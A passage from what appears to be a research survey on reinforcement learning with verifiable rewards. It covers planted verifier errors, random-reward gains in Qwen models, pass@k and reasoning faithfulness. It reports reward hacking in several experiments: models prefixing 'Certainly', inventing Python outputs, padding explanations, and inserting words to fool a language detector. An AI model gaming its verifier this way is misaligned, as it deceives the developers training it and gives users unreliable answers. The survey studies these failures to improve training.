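The loophole seems not to have inflated the benchmark's published scores. *SLR* reports a score of 2% for GPT-5 nano on the hard tier, where checking only the labels would have given it about 77%, so the scoring must already have rejected its lists. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the dataset now includes both checks for every problem, so a developer who trains on SLR-Bench can base the reward on the stricter one.

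Renaming helps here because a list of examples gives a wrong answer. In other tasks, a model can avoid the intended reasoning and still be right. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses a task in which the model sees a function's code and an output, and must find an input that produces that output. The model can work backwards through the code or try inputs until one fits. Both methods earn the reward, and no stricter check of the answer could tell them apart.

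## Planted verifier errors and which of them a model learns to use

When a verifier already has errors, as weak unit tests do, researchers must first find them, and can't easily change one while keeping the rest fixed. Several groups have instead planted errors in a verifier they trust. This lets them choose how often the verifier errs and on which outputs, and use the original as the reference verifier.

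### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, and that nothing else about an answer affects its chance of an error. The expected reward is then $1-\rho^-$ for a correct answer and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one. The difference is

$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

For example, if the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, then $J=0.7$. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time, its average reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. A correct answer receives 0.9 on average, which is 0.525 above that mean, compared with 0.75 above the mean under a perfect verifier. A wrong answer is 0.175 below the mean instead of 0.25. In both cases, the verifier's errors multiply the signal by 0.7. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal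 again but not its direction.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how $J$ affects training. If $J$ is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

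| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction correctly. But each run made only two passes through the data, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

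The two rows with $J=0.3$ suggest that false positives do slightly more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to how quickly the remaining errors disappear late in training, but their formulas for that stage favour the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. Their formula for the whole of training explains the result better. It gives the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one as $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, this gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. On a problem that it solves 80% of the time, the order reverses, and the gap is 0.70 with only false negatives and 1.26 with only false positives.

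Which error is worse may therefore depend on how hard the problems are. That could explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues, cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found random false negatives more damaging on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### How much noise training tolerates

Flipping each verdict with probability $p$ gives $J=1-2p$, so training should still work, though slowly, as long as $p$ is below 50%. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was 0.4.

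Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the set of short Python problems that Zhang also used. For each group of attempts, they reversed all the test results with a set probability. The trained model's score, roughly the share of tests its programs passed, stayed within one point of the noise-free result at probabilities up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and fell sharply at 40% and above. They had only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

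It also matters how the errors are spread within a group. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if $A$ is the list of correct advantages, the average update follows

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A.$$

Flipping whole groups at 10% noise leaves nine groups in ten pushing the model the right way and one pushing it the wrong way. Flipping single attempts can instead put a wrong program ahead of a correct one within a group. At this rate, Plesner and colleagues' model ended at 88.3% with whole-group flips, 86.3% with single-attempt flips and 85.2% with flips of single test results, compared with 88.4% in the noise-free runs. The single-attempt and single-test settings had only two runs each, so these differences are approximate.

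*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) disputes that random errors only slow training, and argues that they lead to a strictly worse model. Gupta and Joshi think the disagreement comes largely from the training set-up. The experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues' own analysis shows that with a KL penalty, the model settles where the pull back towards its starting point balances the reward signal. A smaller $J$ weakens that signal and so lowers the final accuracy, and longer training won't recover the loss.

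### Errors that depend on a word

A model can't make a random verifier error more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors that a model could trigger by what it wrote. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that was exact apart from one planted rule. They then scored the models on 500 new sums with the exact verifier.

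| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
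| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |

A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about three points, while one that accepted every answer containing the word "python" left Qwen unable to do the task. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model stopped improving well below the score it reached without planted errors. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

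The gains in the table partly reflect the model learning to favor correct answers it could already produce. With less random sampling, the untrained Qwen model got 53.3% of the sums right, only about 11 points below its accuracy after the "Certainly" run. In 16 attempts, the untrained model solved 93.8% of the sums at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

The two words did such different damage because the models trained with them answered differently. A model trained with "Certainly" began its reply with the word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every reply contained the word, nearly every attempt passed and the model had nothing more to learn from. A model trained with "python" wrote a short program and then made up the program's output, because it couldn't run code. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one such reply gave about −33.05.

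These errors don't fit the analysis in terms of $J$, because the error rate changes as the model learns. If a trigger word appears in 5% of wrong answers at the start, the verifier has a $J$ of 0.95 and looks excellent. Once the word appears in every answer, the verifier accepts everything and $J$ is zero.

### Which triggers a model takes up

Egashira and colleagues measured whether a trigger tends to accompany good or bad answers, and called this its conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the attempts that contain the trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that attempt $y$ would get from an exact verifier. Then

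$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

Suppose two of four attempts are correct, so the four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one has $C=(1+1-1)/3\approx+0.33$. A phrase in one correct attempt and both wrong ones has $C\approx-0.33$.

They then chose 51 three-word phrases that the untrained OLMo model already used in 5% to 15% of its attempts, and trained the model once with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the range of results. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

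| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained with that loophole kept repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was about as closely tied to wrong answers as "reason step by" but less than half as common. The model trained with it stopped using the phrase as it learned to do the sums, so the loophole did almost no harm. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct working, until the reward no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

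Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a fall in accuracy that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat these as separate factors and don't multiply them. The table shows that the product alone is a poor guide, because a large negative product goes with collapse, but accuracy fell less with the slightly negative product than with either positive one.

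A trigger also has to be rewarded often enough for a model to learn to use it. When "python" earned a reward only half the time it applied, the models didn't learn to exploit it, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi say that the conditional advantage was too low, but that can't be the reason, because $C(t)$ depends on the exact verifier and not on how often the trigger is rewarded. A more likely explanation is that honest attempts came to earn more reward than the trigger. A trigger rewarded half the time earns more than honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time, but less once training has raised their success rate above 50%. A trigger rewarded 80% of the time would remain the better option for longer. In the run with that rate, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse and started to recover only after about 100 steps.

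The model must also be able to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the same false-positive loophole that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

A verifier that makes fewer errors isn't necessarily safer. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one and changed it to accept near misses on only one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the rewards now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. *Wrong the Same Way* similarly reports that two repairs to a verifier removed the same number of errors but led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

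### Rejecting correct answers

When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formula marker, the models stopped using the marker, so their final accuracy barely fell. Egashira and colleagues also tried an extreme version that rejected every answer written in English. At first, this verifier rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. OLMo kept writing in English but added repeated words that misled the language detector.

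Both models had learned a quirk of the verifier, and what Qwen learned would not have helped a user who wanted an answer in English. But the verifier still accepted only correct sums, so the models had to keep getting better at arithmetic to earn more reward. This is possible only when a model can get around the verifier's error. If a verifier rejects every answer to a class of problems, the model gets no learning signal from those problems.

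One kind of error can also change the effect of another. The researchers combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" loophole and rejected any answer to which both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo, which had found a different way around the language rule, collapsed.

### Mixing in a trusted verifier

A developer may have an exact verifier that is too expensive to run on every attempt. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would be enough by alternating it with the flawed one. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten mostly overcame the errors that had caused a plateau, although learning was slower. It didn't prevent the collapse with "python". Preventing that required the exact verifier on every second step.

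In most cases, the models kept writing the trigger and also did the sums correctly. They then learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier. The repaired model is good at arithmetic but still writes the trigger, and a developer who later went back to using only the flawed verifier would have no protection against this habit.

### Explanations with an exact check

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* extends this kind of experiment from answers to reasons. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The model outputs the decision and the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute exactly which features are enough to determine each decision.

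The true score combines precision $P$, the share of the features listed in the model's answer that matter, with recall $R$, the share of the necessary features that the answer lists. The main part of the score is $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose three features determine a decision. An answer that lists only those three scores 1. An answer that lists eight features, including those three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

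The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against seven kinds of degraded verifier. Before training, the model scored 0.731. Where there were two runs, the table gives their average.

| Training verifier | Final true score | Loss against exact verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | |
| Checks only that the named features are enough | 0.653 | 0.22 |
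| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 | 0.18 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 0.16 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 | 0.05 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.663 | 0.21 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 | 0.23 |
| Can't tell similar features apart | 0.825 | 0.05 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.858 | 0.01 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 | 0.01 |

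The first two degraded verifiers give full marks to an explanation that lists everything, and the model learned to pad its answers. In the two runs with the first verifier, the number of features it named rose from between five and six to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other. With the verifier that checked only the decision, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps because it nearly always got the decision right.

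Several faulty verifiers did little harm because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations far too low, but GRPO-style training compares attempts with one another, so an error that shifts every score equally has little effect.

For a given amount of misranking, verifiers that were too generous did more damage than verifiers that were too harsh. The researchers measured the probability $s$ that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and the share $u$ of training steps that carried any signal. Across 13 runs, the loss was roughly

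$$\text{loss}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

with $\beta=1.81$ for generous verifiers and $\beta=0.77$ for harsh ones. If a verifier misranks one pair in five and half of the steps carry a signal, the predicted loss is 0.18 for a generous verifier and 0.08 for a harsh one. The researchers' explanation is that a generous verifier rewards a bad habit the model can adopt, so training moves steadily towards it. A harsh one withholds reward from good explanations, which wastes part of the signal but doesn't give the model anything worse to aim for.

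The ratio of about 2.3 doesn't show that wrong acceptance hurts more in general. A verifier that misread features at random, which made its scores too low overall, did as much total damage at the 15% and 30% rates as the verifier that the model learned to exploit. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 10.5. The verifier that rewarded padding did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of 0.22, and the researchers couldn't explain why it was smaller.

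The model also padded its answers on real access rules published by software projects, which it had not seen in training. It had the best combined score of any version tested there, 0.779, because naming nearly every feature gave it very high recall, but its precision was tied for the lowest. Even a correct reference score can therefore hide a learned habit if it combines the habit's good and bad effects.

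### How general the pattern is

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found the same broad pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular problems, which a model can't trigger at will, lower accuracy gradually or do little harm, as with the weak tests in Zhang's experiments. For example, wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes lowered its mathematics scores by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The worst cases also include errors that nobody planted, as when some models learned stock phrases that fool language-model judges.

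The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results rest on a single run. The choice of model matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a level of random noise that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, but it cheated far less than similar-sized Qwen models in the Countdown-Code experiments. Results from Qwen could overstate both how well other models cope with noise and how readily they learn to exploit a loophole.

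$J$ predicts what a model will do with random errors, but no theory yet predicts what it will do with exploitable ones. Conditional advantage helps, but computing it requires an exact verifier and a known trigger.

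## Gains in mathematics from random rewards

A verifier that decides by coin flip accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects half of all correct ones. Its $J$ is zero, so by Rad and colleagues' analysis, a model trained on its verdicts should learn nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the *DeepSeekMath* group) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such verdicts, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points.

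They trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. It started at 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Anything written in the answer box | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little or got worse with random rewards. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

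Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about mathematics or a verifier's weaknesses, so Qwen can't have learned about either from them. Training must have brought out something the model already had, much as Zhang's coding models kept making errors they had made before training. Some of the gain from correct rewards may also come from what the model already had.

The difference between 29.1 and 21.4 doesn't measure how much the model learned from correct rewards, because the two runs may have improved in different ways. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

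### Clipping and reasoning in code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output too. Answers with code were still right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain.

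Shao and colleagues also made Qwen begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, which suggests why strengthening the habit of writing code doesn't help every model. Rewards for correct answers still improved Qwen when the researchers withheld them from answers containing Python, so these rewards did more than encourage code.

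The proposed cause is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its earlier value. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average until the token's probability passes either limit. Above the upper limit, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse.

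Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, explain how limits on changes in a token's probability can favour common tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can pass either its lower limit of 0.4 or its upper limit of 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.02. The likely token can therefore only be corrected upward, so training makes it more likely.

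When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, the gain didn't appear within 650 steps. In further runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that runs without clipping often improved and some runs with it got worse.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary updates are at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence against the need for clipping than it looks, because updates with random signs largely cancel, whereas small corrections in one direction add up. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total could match that of the ordinary updates after about 17², or 290, updates. The runs that improved without clipping are a better reason to doubt that it is necessary.

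### Test problems in the training data

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

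For example, when given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question from memory, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and answered it correctly.

Random rewards might therefore make the model better at recalling solutions. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and rewarded answers by how close they were to the correct one. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, did not reliably improve with random rewards, and collapsed with inverted rewards. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

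The memorisation is real, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the new problems involve long decimal calculations and so differ from MATH-500 in difficulty and style as well as novelty. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling the final answers. When they changed the story around the problem, Qwen stopped using code. It may have memorised methods that it associates with familiar wording.

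*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network. But it counts a problem as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper needs to prove.

### Stronger starting models

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, that strong models can benefit from random rewards whether or not they have seen the test. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n_c$ correct, a perfect verifier would give the correct ones a total reward above the group mean of

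$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right).$$

Random rewards lose all of the useful signal on average. The amount lost is 4 with 8 correct attempts out of 16, but only 1.75 with 14 correct, so a strong model has less to lose. The formula explains why its training might be more stable, but not why its score would rise by 20 points. The amount lost is also 1.75 for a weak model with only 2 correct attempts.

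The experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable. This shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely improved when trained and tested on harder AIME problems. Contamination could still have contributed to the Llama model's gain, because its base model and its teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

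In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new school-level arithmetic problems to avoid leaked test questions. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same saved attempts with the same random rewards.

| Version that wrote the attempts | Version trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best of 16 runs |
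|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the attempts can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to dormant capability, meaning skills that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

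The best runs inflate the average gains. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. The last row is stronger evidence, because its average gain would still be about 12 points without the best run.

Another experiment replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. A mid-training model that started at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in its best run. When the instruction was also replaced with random tokens, no run exceeded 23%. The model improved at mathematics without practising on any mathematics problems, which is strong evidence that it already had much of the ability it needed. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so some of the gain may have come from learning the format.

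These explanations can all be partly right, since a strong model may have memorised some problems and also have useful habits that training makes more common. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using a random-reward control and testing several model families. The control is especially important for Qwen, which most research on verifier errors uses.

### Learning where to put the answer

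In the original experiment, rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, produced nearly half the gain of rewarding correct answers. Qwen stopped improving when Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, so the format reward, too, had apparently worked by encouraging code and not just by correcting the format.

The starting score can also be too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with the official chat template, the fixed text that formats a prompt as a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu say that several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, similarly underestimate the starting models in their comparisons.

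In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much this matters outside mathematics. Lyu took models before and after RLVR on mathematics and scored their answers to general multiple-choice tests twice, once with programs copied from public code, most of which look first or only in the answer box, and once with a program that also finds answers stated in the text.

For four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public grading programs and 4.0 points with Lyu's, so about 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. Using language models to grade a sample of the responses instead gave a figure of 77%. In one example, the untrained model wrote that the answer was "B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that checked only the box marked the untrained model's answer wrong.

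However, format explained almost none of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair of models trained by another method. It also explained almost none on MATH-500 and GSM8K, because the models already boxed nearly all their answers there.

### What pass@k can show

If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-s)^k$. A success rate of 1% becomes a 92% chance with 256 attempts. Pass@k with a large $k$ can therefore reveal abilities that a model rarely uses. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

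| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is far more useful if it gets one attempt, but it has nearly stopped finding the solution to problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The starting model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that a trained model could solve.

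They conclude that RLVR makes existing ability more reliable without creating new reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's transcripts, by contrast, raised pass@k throughout. As further support, they showed that a trained model's answers were already quite probable under a starting model, though they tested this on only two problems.

Pass@k can overstate or understate a model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Conversely, a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

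### Scoring the reasoning too

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answers that are correct by luck inflate the starting models' scores. They counted an attempt as a success only if a language model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

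Their theorem explains how rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with probability $\beta$. If a share $p$ of attempts contains sound reasoning, then in a large group its average advantage is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, sound attempts average +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training favours sound reasoning on average, although each lucky guess still gets +1.69.

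This answers the worry about luck better than the worry about new ability. The theorem applies only if the model already makes some sound attempts, and making those more common is still selection. Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand and found that their starting model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it could solve. The sample is small and GSM8K is easy, but the result suggests that luck doesn't explain the whole pattern.

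### Longer training and lost solutions

Another reply is that the experiments stopped too early. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after RLVR and suggested that earlier runs had too few updates and too narrow a range of problems. But in the run that Yue and colleagues followed over time, longer training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while pass@256 kept falling.

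*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps explain how both sides could be right. It tracks individual problems instead of the total. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including some from a separate benchmark, but more problems stopped being solvable. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide new successes. This is among the best evidence of 2026 that RLVR can extend what a model can do, although the starting model might have solved some of the newly solvable problems with another 256 attempts.

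*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports comparable figures for GRPO, with the model losing 6.3% of the problems it could originally solve and gaining 5.4%. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a model is most likely to lose the problems it rarely solves. If a correct approach appears in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will miss it 92% of the time. Training therefore seldom rewards that approach, and updates from other problems can make it even rarer.

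Training that raises pass@1 doesn't always lower pass@k for larger k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. By contrast, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training OLMo-2-1B raised its pass@1 on GSM8K from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still think training only made existing ability more reliable, because simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity got no better at detecting planted reasoning errors. Those classifiers test one kind of internal change, so their results don't rule out others.

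*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method adds teacher guidance on problems near or beyond a model's limit, so some of the new ability probably came from the teacher rather than the verifier.

### Combining old skills

A model could also gain a new ability by combining skills it already has. A model that can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ separately may still need to learn to compute $f(g(x))$. Yuan, Chen and colleagues reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning can teach this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of problems, passing each result to the next. After fine-tuning on two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five, but without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the models could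 do the individual parts.

That is the clearest evidence from 2026 of a limit on what RLVR can create, because the missing skill was so close to ones the models already had. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. Reinforcement learning made models much better at individual skills, but the models rarely combined them, and their accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero.

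Training on combined problems works better than training on separate ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs scored 10 to 29 points higher on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% instead of 46.4%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough to teach models to combine them.

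Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions to the number puzzle Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and use arrangements of operations they hadn't seen in training. The models learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before deeply nested ones, some of which they still struggled with.

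These models learned more than the answers to particular problems, because they could apply old steps in longer or different solutions. Whether that counts as new ability depends partly on how often the starting model could already do it. *Composition-RL* averages accuracy over eight attempts, so its figures don't show whether the model learned to link three problems or could already do so occasionally. Giving the starting model hundreds of attempts at the same linked problems, and checking each intermediate answer, would help show which is true.

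## Models trained on final answers, graded on their reasoning and in other fields

A model trained with a verifier that checks only the final answer could get better at a task while its written reasoning gets worse. To find out whether this happens, researchers have graded the reasoning of such models as well as their answers, and tested the models in fields they weren't trained on.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

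In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. They measured two properties of the model's reasoning before and after training.

The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures whether the answer depends on what the model wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and made the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens of reasoning. Then

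$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives its eventual answer a 10% chance during the first half of its reasoning and a 90% chance from then on. With logarithms to base 2, CIR is about 0.27. If the chance is 90% from the first word, CIR is 0, because the reasoning made no difference.

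The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could reach the answer from the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini reads the reasoning with the final answer removed and tries to reach an answer from it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Reasoning can skip steps and still pass, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

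Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was practically fixed before it started to reason. On a task about rearranging matrices, for example, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model trained on a logic puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from the prompt.

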